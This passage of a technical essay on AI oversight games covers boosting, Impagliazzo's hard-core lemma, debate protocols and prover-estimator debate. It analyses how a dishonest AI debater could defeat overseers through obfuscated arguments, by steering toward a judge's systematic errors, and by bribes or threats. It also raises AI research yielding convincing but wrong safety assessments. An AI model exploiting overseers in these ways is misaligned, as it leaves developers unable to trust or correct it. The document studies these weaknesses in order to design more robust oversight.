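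A third prediction is that the guarantee holds for the mixture of strategies from all rounds, not for the last strategy. Research on image classifiers supports this. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studied a game between a classifier and an attacker who alters images to cause errors. It proved that no equilibrium exists when both players are deterministic, and that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. On a standard set of small photographs, the randomised defence classified 55 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 42 percent for ordinary adversarial training. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) showed that approximate equilibria always exist when both sides can randomise, and gave algorithms for learning the mixture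 of classifiers.

Developers of language models normally deploy only the final version. A single model that samples its replies could in principle reproduce a mixture of defenders, but only if training somehow averages over the earlier versions. Amin and colleagues partly do this by training each model on the data from all previous rounds. Self-play that updates only the latest model does not average over earlier versions, so the final defender may fail on attacks that an earlier one handled. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar loss in debate, where agents that have learned to be honest might forget how to answer a liar.

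Finally, weight should gather on wrong labels. Each time a rule handles a mislabelled case correctly, a boosting algorithm counts an error and raises the case's weight. Schapire reports that boosting seems especially susceptible to noise in the data, and that the cases with the highest weights often turn out to be mislabelled or inherently ambiguous, which he notes makes AdaBoost useful for finding such cases. In an oversight game, the corresponding cases are those where the judge or reward model marks good behaviour as bad. An attacker rewarded for the defender's apparent failures will return to those prompts as long as the defender appears to fail on them, and the defender will learn to satisfy the mistaken score.

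## The view that the opponent will find cases where no overseer beats chance

A developer whose overseer scores some cases wrongly can look for a better overseer or let several overseers vote. The pessimistic view of oversight games is that the opponent will defeat these overseers too, by moving weight between cases until it finds some on which no available overseer does better than a coin flip. This view rests on the same minimax theorem as the optimistic one.

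If the value of the boosting game is 1/2 or more, the opponent can weight the cases so that every rule is wrong at least half the time. Equal weights on the four cases did this in the earlier example with rules A, B and C.

This is a weak threat on its own. The opponent can put all the weight on one very unusual or mislabelled case, so even an overseer that errs once in a billion cases fails to beat chance. Supporting the pessimistic view requires showing that the cases that defeat the overseers make up a substantial share of all cases.

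### The hard-core lemma

Russell Impagliazzo proved such a result in *Hard-core Distributions for Somewhat Hard Problems* (1995). Suppose a function takes *n* bits and returns yes or no, and every circuit (a network of elementary logic operations) with at most *s* operations gets it wrong on at least a fraction δ of the 2ⁿ inputs. Then, for any ε above zero, there is a weighting of the inputs on which every circuit with at most *s*′ operations is right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where *s*′ is smaller than *s* and proportional to ε²δ²*s*. No input has a weight above 1/(δ2ⁿ), so the weighting covers at least a fraction δ of the inputs.

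According to the lemma, all the smaller circuits are practically guessing on a common set of inputs, about one percent of the total. Without the lemma, one might expect each circuit to fail on its own scattered one percent. A weighting concentrated on the common set is called a hard-core distribution.

The same reasoning works for a list of *N* questions and any set of judges. Suppose that every majority vote of *t* judges from the set (the same judge may vote more than once) fails on at least a fraction δ of the questions, counting a tie as a failure. If *t* is at least (ln *N*)/(2ε²), there is a weighting on which no judge in the set is right with probability above 1/2 + ε, and no question has a weight above 1/(δ*N*). Impagliazzo credited the minimax proof to Noam Nisan. For judges, it runs as follows:

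1. Set up a zero-sum game in which one player picks a judge and the opponent picks δ*N* questions, which then get equal weight. The judge's accuracy on those questions is the first player's gain. A mixed strategy for the opponent is a weighting in which no question exceeds 1/(δ*N*).
2. If the value of the game is at most 1/2 + ε, the opponent's best mixture is the weighting we want.
3. Suppose instead that the value is higher. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of judges then has an accuracy above 1/2 + ε against every choice of δ*N* questions.
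4. Call a question bad if a judge drawn from this mixture gets it right with probability at most 1/2 + ε. There must be fewer than δ*N* bad questions, or the opponent could pick δ*N* of them and hold the mixture to 1/2 + ε.
5. Draw *t* judges from the mixture and let them vote. On any question that is not bad, the vote fails with probability below exp(−2ε²*t*), which is at most 1/*N*. The expected number of failures on these questions is therefore below one, so some draw of *t* judges has none.
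6. The vote of those judges fails only on bad questions, which number fewer than δ*N*. This contradicts the assumption that every vote fails on at least δ*N* questions, so the value cannot be higher than 1/2 + ε.

With 1,000 questions, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the required *t* is 1,382. If no vote of 1,382 judges is right on more than 90 percent of the questions, there is some weighting, spread over at least 100 questions, under which every individual judge is at most 55 percent accurate.

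The lemma is the dual of boosting. Boosting produces an accurate vote if, for every weighting, some rule has an edge. By the lemma, if no vote is accurate, there is a weighting on which no rule has an edge. A single procedure can deliver either result. A developer runs boosting with a cap on the weight of any one case, and in each round the weak learner looks for a rule with an edge of at least ε. If it finds one in every round, the final vote is right on all but a small fraction of the cases. If it fails in some round, that round's weighting is hard-core for the rules it can find. Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio pointed out in *Boosting and Hard-Core Sets* (1999) that Impagliazzo's other proof of the lemma is a boosting algorithm of this kind.

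The pessimist concludes that if a collection of judges can't reach near-perfect accuracy by voting, there is a sizeable set of questions on which every judge is guessing. An opponent rewarded for the judges' mistakes has a strong incentive to look for those questions.

The optimist can reply that hardness is relative to a class of overseers. With equal weights on the four cases, A, B and C each do no better than chance, but their majority vote is still right on three of the four. Similarly, the weighting in Impagliazzo's lemma is hard for circuits with *s*′ operations, but a larger circuit may do well on it. A judge with a calculator, a search engine or a different education may be accurate on the questions that defeat everyone else. But the lemma applies again to the enlarged set of judges as long as their votes still fail on some fraction of the questions, so adding judges helps only to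 the extent that it shrinks that fraction.

### When beating a coin flip is not enough

In the lemma, as in basic boosting, a judge picks one of two answers and all errors are equally bad. *Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) works out how accurate a weak learner has to be when these conditions do not hold.

With *k* possible answers, random guessing has an error of (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is 3/4 for four answers. A learner that guarantees a slightly smaller error on every weighting beats guessing, but boosting cannot always turn it into a learner with a small error. What boosting can achieve changes at error thresholds of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to (*k* − 1)/*k*. For four answers, the thresholds have the following effect.

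| Error the learner guarantees on every weighting | Error that boosting can reach |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | As small as desired |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Between 2/3 and 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 3/4 or more | No improvement on guessing |

A small example shows why a learner can get stuck at an accuracy of 1/2. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and a judge can narrow them down to A and B but can't choose between those two. The correct answer is A for question 1 and B for question 2. One rule always picks A and another always picks B. For any weighting of the two questions, one of these rules has an accuracy of at least 1/2, twice the 25 percent expected from guessing. Yet the rules give the same pair of outputs on both questions, so no method of combining those outputs can return A for the first question and B for the second.

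Debate partly avoids the problem because the judge chooses between only two answers, which returns the threshold to 1/2. But the judge then has to tell the true answer from the most convincing false one. In the example, an opponent defending a false answer to question 1 would choose B, because that is the only comparison on which the judge does no better than chance. The liars in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment learned to do something similar, mostly claiming an 8 or a 9.

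The threshold also moves when the two kinds of error carry different losses. Suppose an overseer must pass or block each of a model's replies, with a loss of 1 for passing a harmful reply and 0.1 for blocking a harmless one. A fair coin has an expected loss of 0.5 on a harmful reply. A coin that blocks with probability 10/11 has an expected loss of 1/11 on a harmful reply, because it passes one in eleven, and 10/11 × 0.1 = 1/11 on a harmless one. An overseer that guarantees an average loss of 0.2 on every weighting therefore has a better guarantee than the fair coin but a worse one than the biased coin, which ignores the replies.

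Bressan and colleagues prove that the best biased coin marks the exact threshold when there are two labels. If the two kinds of error cost *w*₊ and *w*₋, the threshold is

V = *w*₊*w*₋ / (*w*₊ + *w*₋)

and this is the value of a small zero-sum game in which one player picks a label and the other picks the truth. A coin achieves any guarantee of V or more, and boosting can bring any guarantee below V down to an arbitrarily small cost. With two labels there is nothing in between.

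In the example, suppose the overseers guarantee a cost of 0.08, a little below 1/11 ≈ 0.091. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of overseers has an expected cost of at most 0.08 on every reply. On a harmful reply, at most 8 percent of the vote can be for passing it, so at least 92 percent is for blocking. On a harmless reply, at most 80 percent can be for blocking. A developer who blocks a reply only when more than 86 percent of the vote is for blocking makes no mistakes. As the guarantee rises to 1/11, the gap between the two limits closes at 10/11.

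The threshold only matters for guarantees stated as costs. An overseer with an accuracy above 1/2 on every weighting can still be boosted into a vote that makes no errors, and that vote has zero cost whatever cost is assigned to each type of error. The pessimist can take from the result a warning that average cost can mislead when missed harms have a much higher cost than false alarms, because an overseer can then keep its average cost low by blocking nearly everything.

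### Obfuscated arguments

The hard-core lemma guarantees that hard cases exist but doesn't show what they look like in a debate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a plausible kind in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). An obfuscated argument is one that both debaters know contains a flaw that neither can feasibly find. Primality testing provides an example.

Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She argues that it has no factor between 2 and its square root, which is about 2¹⁰²⁴. She splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob has to say which claim is false, and Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 1,024 steps, a single candidate is left, and the judge checks whether it divides the number.

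This debate has the same form as the one about counting primes in the previous section, which a sufficiently capable Bob always won. Here Bob has limited computing power. He can run a fast test that shows a number is composite without revealing a factor, so he knows that one of Alice's two claims is false. But picking the right half at every step would give him a factor, and no known method can factor numbers of this size in a feasible time on ordinary computers. If he picks at random, his chance of finishing on the factor is about one in 2¹⁰²⁴. Alice can't find the factor either, but the judge awards her the debate because the candidate Bob ends on doesn't divide the number.

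Letting Bob object that the argument must be wrong somewhere doesn't help the judge, because an honest Alice would give exactly the same argument about a number that really is prime, and a dishonest Bob could make the same objection to it. The judge would have to either accept the objection and reject sound arguments along with unsound ones, or ignore it and let both through.

In this case the judge can ignore the debate and run the primality test, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way of turning an easy question into hard subclaims. Most questions worth debating have no such test. A large change to a computer program, for instance, may fail in a way that neither the debater who wrote it nor the debater who reviews it can readily identify. Barnes also saw human debaters produce obfuscated arguments without prompting in experiments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take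 as a sign that debate may lead to such arguments in some settings.

One can infer from this that obfuscated arguments form a distribution on which the judge's edge is close to zero. This goes beyond what Barnes and Christiano showed, but the prime number example illustrates it. Suppose half of the debates concern primes, the other half concern products of two large primes, and Alice always uses the interval argument. The last candidate is almost never a factor, so a judge who checks only the final step sides with Alice in almost every debate and is right in about half of them. Other judges who rely only on the transcript do no better, because the transcripts look alike in both cases.

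Progress in factoring doesn't remove the problem, because Alice can choose a larger number. Multiplying two longer primes takes her very little extra work, while factoring their product by the best known method on ordinary computers gets much harder as the product gets longer. Even if someone found a fast factoring method, Alice could use any other problem in which it is much easier to know that a flaw exists than to find it.

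Supporters of debate accept that the problem is serious. Buhl and colleagues list solving obfuscated arguments among the conditions for using debate to align a system's training goals with what its developers want. The best reply is that how hard the problem is depends on the rules of the debate as well as on the judge. Bob loses because the rules require him to locate the flaw, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have designed rules under which he only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. But new rules can achieve only so much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) argues that further progress requires giving up an assumption common to all earlier theory of debate, that the judge is a black box which the protocol can query without any information about how the judge reasons.

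### Systematic errors by the judge

Obfuscation can defeat even a judge who never makes a mistake about the last step, and the opponent can also exploit the mistakes that human judges do make. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, analyses these mistakes. It models the human judge as an oracle, a function that takes a question and returns an answer with some randomness. A debate reduces a large question to a few calls to this oracle about small questions.

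Random errors are fairly harmless because the protocol can repeat a question and use the most common answer. If a judge is right 70 percent of the time and errs independently each time, the majority of 101 answers is almost certainly correct. Repetition doesn't fix systematic errors, because a judge who holds a false belief will give the same wrong answer every time. The protocol then has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

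UK AISI points out that whether the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, in unknown places, depends entirely on how the questions arise. Errors might be rare among the questions people normally face but very common among those that trained debaters put to the judge, because debaters may steer towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within that fraction.

If a judge errs on 1 percent of ordinary questions and the debaters cannot make any question more than 10 times as common as usual, the judge's error rate in debates is at most 10 percent. To reduce the judge to chance, they must make the questions it gets wrong 50 times as common. The rules of ordinary debate don't prevent this, since a debater can steer every debate to the same kind of question.

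A dishonest debater also has many arguments to choose from and needs only one of them to work. Suppose the debater can support a false answer with 300 lines of argument, each ending in a separate small question, and the judge is wrong on one percent of such questions, independently. The chance that at least one line ends in a mistake is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. This figure is an upper limit for this simple model, because an honest opponent may be able to steer the debate away from some of those endings. Still, a judge with 99 percent accuracy could be wrong about nearly every question that a skilled dishonest debater chooses to contest.

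UK AISI proposes a partial remedy that puts the burden on Alice, the debater who claims that a statement is true. Her opponent, Bob, may mark any set of questions that makes up at most ε of a reference distribution. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he may replace the judge's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors on any such set. She can no longer win by exploiting a small set of mistakes, because Bob can mark it. The set of marked questions would be far too large to write down, so UK AISI suggests storing a copy of Bob from the start of the debate and asking the copy whether it would reject a given question.

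The remedy makes the protocol reject some true answers. One commenter on the post described a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can mark every one of them and win, even when Alice is right. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε on questions that have no ground truth. A reply suggests estimating it by using more experts and more time on some of the questions, or raising ε until the protocol is no longer useful and then lowering it a little. Under the second option, ε depends on how much usefulness developers are willing to give up and is a poor measure of how often the judge is wrong.

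Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata extended the worry to debates that repeatedly split a question into smaller ones, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Systematic errors by the judge can let dishonest debaters win, as Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise the argument in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Voudouris and colleagues argue that a judge's worst-case performance over all the claims an adversary could reach matters most, and that average accuracy is a poor guide to it. They suggest replacing the single judge with a diverse jury, but leave open how jurors should weigh their confidence, whether they should deliberate, and whether humans and AI models should serve on the same jury.

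A jury's majority vote works under the same condition as a boosted vote. If 1,001 jurors err independently and each is right 55 percent of the time on a given question, the majority is right about 99.9 percent of the time, but if each is right 45 percent of the time, that figure falls to about 0.1 percent. A large jury is therefore less accurate than a single juror on every question that the typical juror is likely to get wrong, and a dishonest debater will seek out those questions.

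Jurors with similar backgrounds also tend to make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), which studied small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect. If each of *K* jurors errs with probability ε, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then the variance of the share of wrong votes is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

If seven jurors are each wrong 30 percent of the time, the majority is wrong when the share of wrong votes is more than 20 points above its average. With independent errors, the standard deviation of that share is about 17 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 35 points, and it stays above 32 points however many jurors are added. With a correlation of 1, the jury is no better than one juror. Voudouris and colleagues accordingly predict that majority votes will preserve biases that the jurors share.

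Diversity therefore has to mean that on each question most jurors are free of the relevant bias. Otherwise the jury will get the question wrong, as rules A, B and C all did on case 4. Some human biases are probably common enough to have the same effect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the tendency to favour what one already believes can produce systematic errors in oversight. It would be hard to assemble a jury without that tendency.

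Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, apply the concern to AI safety research. They argue that much of this research consists of tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AI systems that do the research could then produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, even without deliberate sabotage. They add that debate may not help, because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If a debate splits a safety assessment into ten claims, the judge may count one piece of evidence ten times.

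The judge can also make errors that aren't errors of reasoning. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares the judge's errors to bugs in a program and notes that debaters might try bribes or threats. These would work even if the debater couldn't carry them out, as long as the judge believed them.

### Whether the opponent can find the hard cases

Even if hard cases exist, a real opponent has to find them with limited computing power and a limited number of attempts. Suppose the judge errs on one in a million of the arguments that a debater currently makes. Over 100,000 training debates, the debater has less than a 10 percent chance of coming across even one of these errors. Unless it does, the reward does not train it to make more arguments of that kind.

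A debater can exploit a judge's errors much more easily if they follow a pattern. If a judge tends to believe any claim that comes with precise figures, a debater that exploits this once can exploit it everywhere, and training will quickly reinforce the habit. When errors have no pattern, finding one does not help the debater find the next. UK AISI makes a similar point about its remedy, a protocol that, with limited debaters, can only take account of sets of questions that have an efficient description. UK AISI is unsure how much of the guarantee remains in that case. A dishonest debater of the same ability has the same limitation, so it cannot deliberately aim for errors that it has no efficient way of recognising.

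This reply works best against the hard-core lemma, which places no limit on how complicated the opponent's weighting may be. It works less well against systematic human errors, since common biases have short descriptions and language models' training data includes a great deal of writing about them. It hardly works against obfuscated arguments. Alice can multiply two primes to make a number that Bob cannot factor, so she does not have to search for one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this imbalance more generally, noting that a dishonest debater can use an efficient strategy to leave an honest opponent with an intractable problem.

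## The view that the game can be redesigned to guarantee an edge

That imbalance depends on the rule that Bob must locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed an alternative, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob (the estimator) gives probabilities for the subclaims and Alice (the prover) must show where those probabilities are wrong. If neither of them can find the flaw in Alice's argument, she can't show this, and Bob wins.

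Under such rules, the opponent gains nothing by reaching the cases where everyone is guessing, because Bob can say openly that he is guessing, so developers don't have to hope that the opponent never reaches them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presented an earlier protocol that lets an honest debater win in polynomial time with a constant number of human judgements, but it requires the debaters to write out the complete argument, however long it is.

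### How prover-estimator debate works

The protocol applies to a yes-or-no question whose answer follows from *q* subclaims. Each subclaim follows from *q* smaller ones, and so on for *d* levels, down to claims a human can judge directly.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
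3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice lists *q* subclaims. A fixed rule determines the answer to the current claim from the answers to the subclaims.
5. Bob gives a probability for every possible pattern of true and false among the subclaims. Three subclaims have eight patterns.
6. A random draw from Bob's probabilities produces one pattern, and the rule turns it into an answer to the current claim (1 for true, 0 for false). If Alice said "too low", she earns this number minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
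7. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, with the probability that Bob's estimates imply for it, and the players return to step 3.
8. After *d* levels, a human judges the current claim, and the verdict replaces the random draw in step 6.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. A multiplier raises the stakes each round, so the final human check counts most. At that point Alice must also supply the evidence behind the claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor the evidence to the path the debate has taken.

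Suppose Bob says that a change to a program works with probability 0.9. Alice replies that this is too high and lists three subclaims that must all be true for the change to work. If Bob's new estimates imply that all three are true with probability 0.6, Alice earns 0.3 on average, before the multiplier. If she had said "too low", she would have lost 0.3. If his new estimates also imply 0.9, she earns nothing on average, whichever she says. Alice can therefore profit only by predicting the direction in which Bob will contradict himself or the human judge.

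### One hidden flaw among many subclaims

Suppose Alice's conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true. Both players know that exactly one is false, but neither can tell which. Under the old rules Bob has to guess, and he finds the false one a tenth of the time. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way at three levels, he reaches it in one debate out of a thousand.

Under the new rules, Bob assigns a probability of 1/10 to each of the ten patterns with exactly one false subclaim. Each subclaim therefore has a probability of 0.9, and the conclusion has a probability of zero, in line with what Bob knows. Suppose Alice picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.9 is too low, and a human checks it. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, and she does no better by saying "too high". If she hides the flaw again among ten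 smaller subclaims, Bob gives each of them a 1/100 chance of being false, so a correct "too low" gains her only 0.01.

The example also shows why Bob has to give probabilities for whole patterns. If he gave each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and treated them as independent, his probability that all ten are true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Alice could then profit from the gap between 0.35 and the zero he gave the conclusion.

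The same thing happens in the primality debate from the previous section. Bob can report that the number is composite and spread his probability for the factor's location over the intervals that Alice proposes. When only one candidate is left, his probability that it divides the number is tiny, so he loses almost nothing when the judge finds that it does not.

### Why honest arguments have to be stable

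A dishonest Bob can use the same estimates against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still assign probability 1/10 to each pattern with exactly one false subclaim. His probability for each subclaim is then off by only 0.1, but together his estimates imply that a true conclusion is certainly false. Alice can answer every subclaim correctly, but she can expose an error of only 0.1, whichever one she picks. The protocol therefore cannot distinguish this debate from one in which an honest Bob faces a hidden flaw.

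Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success only for arguments that tolerate small errors. They call a step of an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. A smaller ρ means a more robust step. For a conclusion that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. A step with *q* subclaims has a ρ of at most *q*, because the conclusion can only be wrong if at least one subclaim is.

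Their example of a stable step is the claim that most published studies support a drug, when two thirds of them do. The majority would be overturned only if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, no longer supported the drug. If each supporting study is flawed with probability ε, the share of flawed ones averages ε, so it can reach a quarter with probability at most 4ε. The step therefore has ρ = 4. Bob can reach this limit by choosing a quarter of the supporting studies at random and calling exactly those flawed.

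For other majorities, the same calculation gives ρ = 2 when all the studies agree, 6 when 60 percent agree and 51 when 51 percent agree. In general ρ = 1 + 1/*m*, where *m* is the margin of the vote, which also measured how safely a boosted vote was right. A narrow majority is fragile in debate for the same reason a vote with small margins is fragile in boosting.

If Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim in her argument and every step is ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. This is the protocol's guarantee for an honest prover, called completeness.

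The proof relies on the rising stakes. With two levels and ρ = 4, the initial reward is 1/64, and the stakes in the next three rounds are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose the right answer is yes and Bob gives it a probability of zero, so Alice doesn't get the 1/64. To stay consistent, he must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim, and then by at least 1/16 about some claim at the level below. Alice always picks the subclaim he is most wrong about.

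| When Bob's error comes out | Size of the error | Stake | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gives honest estimates in the first round | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| He gives honest estimates in the second round | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| The human check exposes him | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

Whenever Bob stops lying, he loses at least 1/16 to avoid losing 1/64. Because of stability, he can shrink his error by at most a factor of four per level, and the stakes rise by the same factor.

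### The soundness proof as boosting

The guarantee against a dishonest prover, called soundness, does not need stability. For any strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and who holds her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a small number that Bob can reduce by using more computation. A prover who lies on a fifth of the questions therefore earns at most 80 percent of the guaranteed honest reward, plus η.

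To achieve this, Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, even if they are inaccurate. A test takes a question, a pattern of answers and Bob's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1, using a small amount of computation and some calls to Alice's strategy. The test's advantage is the difference between its average on the true patterns and its average on patterns drawn from Bob's probabilities. If every such test has an advantage below δ, a player with Alice's abilities can't distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth.

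Her reward in each round is a test of this kind, so replacing the random pattern with the true one would change it by less than δ on average. With the true pattern, her reward depends on whether she can tell in which direction Bob's previous estimate was wrong, and this earns her less than δ. She can therefore gain less than 2δ per round by exploiting his estimates.

The following procedure constructs suitable probabilities for a fixed Alice. *Z* is the set of possible answer patterns, and |*Z*| is their number.

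1. Give every pattern the probability 1/|*Z*| on every question.
2. Look for a test with an advantage of at least δ.
3. If there is one, add a small multiple of the test's output to the probability of each pattern (or subtract it, if the test scores Bob's patterns higher than the true ones). Then adjust the results so that they are valid probabilities again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such test is left.

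Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as online gradient descent, a standard low-regret method. One can also read it as boosting, though this is an inference. In that reading, the search for a test corresponds to the weak learner, and δ to the edge. Each successful test corrects the combined estimator where it is wrong, just as each new rule in boosting corrects the combined vote.

A regret bound limits the number of corrections. Count the advantage in each round as Bob's loss. The true answers would have had a loss of zero in every round, since no test can distinguish the truth from itself. The regret bound for gradient descent says that Bob's average loss over T rounds exceeds that of any fixed choice by at most 3√(|*Z*|/T). Since his loss is at least δ in every round in which the search succeeds, δ ≤ 3√(|*Z*|/T), and so

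T ≤ 9|*Z*| / δ²

With three subclaims and δ = 0.1, the number of corrections is at most 9 × 8 / 0.01 = 7,200. As in boosting, making the edge ten times smaller raises this limit a hundredfold, to 720,000. But the limit does not depend on the number of questions or the number of strategies available to Alice. An existing algorithm for the same problem has a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies. For a neural network, this logarithm is roughly the number of weights, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed an algorithm without that factor.

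However, nobody can run the procedure, because measuring a test's advantage requires the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. A booster, by contrast, is given the labels of its training cases. The proof shows only that a small estimator exists, and debate training would have to find one using rewards alone.

### Indistinguishability and hard-core sets

The idea of absorbing every successful test into an estimator is older than debate as an oversight method. Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved a general version in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009). For any function, however complex, and any class of tests, there is a simple approximation that no test in the class can distinguish from the function. They used this result to derive Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma.

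For yes-or-no questions, the derivation assumes that every simple rule is wrong on at least one percent of the questions. It uses an estimator whose probabilities the tests cannot distinguish from the right answers, and weights each question by the distance between its right answer (1 or 0) and the estimator's probability. Under this weighting, no test can predict the answers much better than chance, because a test that did could also distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the right answers.

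The weighting is also spread widely. If someone turns the estimator into a yes-or-no rule by answering "yes" when its estimate is above a random threshold, the chance of an error on a question equals the distance for that question. Some fixed threshold errs no more often than the random threshold does on average. Since every simple rule errs on at least one percent of the questions, the average distance must be at least 0.01, so the weight covers at least one percent of the questions.

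The pessimist's opponent benefits from questions on which the best simple estimator is unsure or wrong, and in ordinary debate an opponent wins by steering toward them. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's probabilities already include his uncertainty, so Alice gains nothing from it unless she knows something that he does not.

Computer scientists studying fairness arrived at a closely related condition. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which the forecast is 30 percent. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a large collection, such as patients of each age and sex. A test that uses both the case and the forecast can detect a mismatch between forecasts and outcomes in any group at any forecast value, so forecasts that pass all such tests are multicalibrated. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the general property, called outcome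 indistinguishability, in 2021. Bob's guarantee is a close variant of it.

The link to boosting is explicit in this literature. According to *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Ira Globus-Harris and colleagues showed in 2023 that a weak learning condition determines when multicalibration with respect to one class of functions makes forecasts as accurate as the best function in another class.

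### The equilibrium and its limits

Completeness and soundness together make honesty Alice's best strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader in such an equilibrium commits to the strategy with the highest payoff, given that the follower will see it and play a best response. Alice has to lead because the soundness proof constructs Bob's estimator from her fixed strategy. The order of play matters because the definition doesn't allow mixed strategies, so von Neumann's theorem does not apply.

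For a parameter ε, the equilibrium theorem requires that Alice can answer all the subclaims on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the questions, and that her argument is stable on all but the same fraction. It also requires each player's reward to be within ε/ρ^(*d*+1) of the best available to it. If these conditions hold, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

In a three-level argument where a majority of three subclaims settles each claim, every step has ρ of at most 2. For 95 percent accuracy, ε is 0.01, and the players must come within 0.01/16, or about 0.0006, of their best rewards. The proof also needs η to be that small, which requires a δ of about 0.00009 and raises the limit on corrections from 7,200 to about nine billion. This is a worst-case bound, and a practical estimator might need far fewer corrections, but the requirements tighten quickly as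 debates get deeper.

The bound on the size of Bob's strategy also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, *q*, because he needs a probability for each of 2^*q* patterns. Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound by more than eight, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a small constant. That assumption fits poorly with the drug studies example, where stability comes from having many pieces of evidence, since thirty studies have more than a billion patterns.

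Stability does make training more practical. If Bob has to find a single flaw by guessing among three subclaims at each of ten levels, he succeeds about once in 59,000 debates. Under the new protocol, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels. For ten levels and ρ = 2, ρ^*d* is 1,024.

These guarantees all apply to averages over a fixed distribution of questions. The outcome of a single debate is only loosely correlated with who is right, so a judge cannot rely on it to settle one important question. The rewards are meant to train a debater whose answers are usually correct.

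The protocol also rejects some true answers. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, but for some questions every argument she can find may be unstable. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since a single wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for less precise subclaims. Buhl and colleagues think instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because the protocol then returns no answer instead of a false one. They add that it would not be very useful if many relevant questions lacked stable arguments.

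The redesign also does not correct the mistakes of the human who judges the last round. Buhl and colleagues must still assume that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the claims that reach the judge. If the judge and Alice hold the same false belief and Bob does not, the judge will penalise Bob in the last round for being right.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the conditional probabilities of subclaims, whereas the corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability. The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the mistake. The argument with ten true subclaims suggests why the distinction matters. If Bob assigns probability 1/10 to each pattern with one false subclaim, each subclaim's overall probability falls only from 1 to 0.9, but the probability that the tenth is true,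 given that the other nine are, falls from 1 to 0. A definition that covered only small changes in conditional probabilities would leave out this attack, which Bob is free to use.

### Combining predictors who see different evidence

Prover-estimator debate gives an honest player an edge by changing what the dishonest player must do. Other research starts from an explicit weak learning condition and examines when several limited advisers can together match a much better one.

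In *Collaborative Prediction*, two parties see different information about the same cases. A doctor might notice a patient's manner, while a model has the patient's scans. The parties take turns predicting a number between 0 and 1, and each may revise its prediction after seeing the other's, but they never share their information. They aim to predict as well as the best model in some class that uses both kinds of information.

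Collina and colleagues assume that on any distribution of cases where some joint model beats the best constant prediction by γ in squared error, at least one party has a model that beats the constant by *w*(γ) using only that party's information. The value of *w*(γ) is positive whenever γ is. This resembles the condition in boosting, except that the baseline is a constant prediction instead of a coin flip. It is a weaker assumption, because it requires an edge only where a joint model has one.

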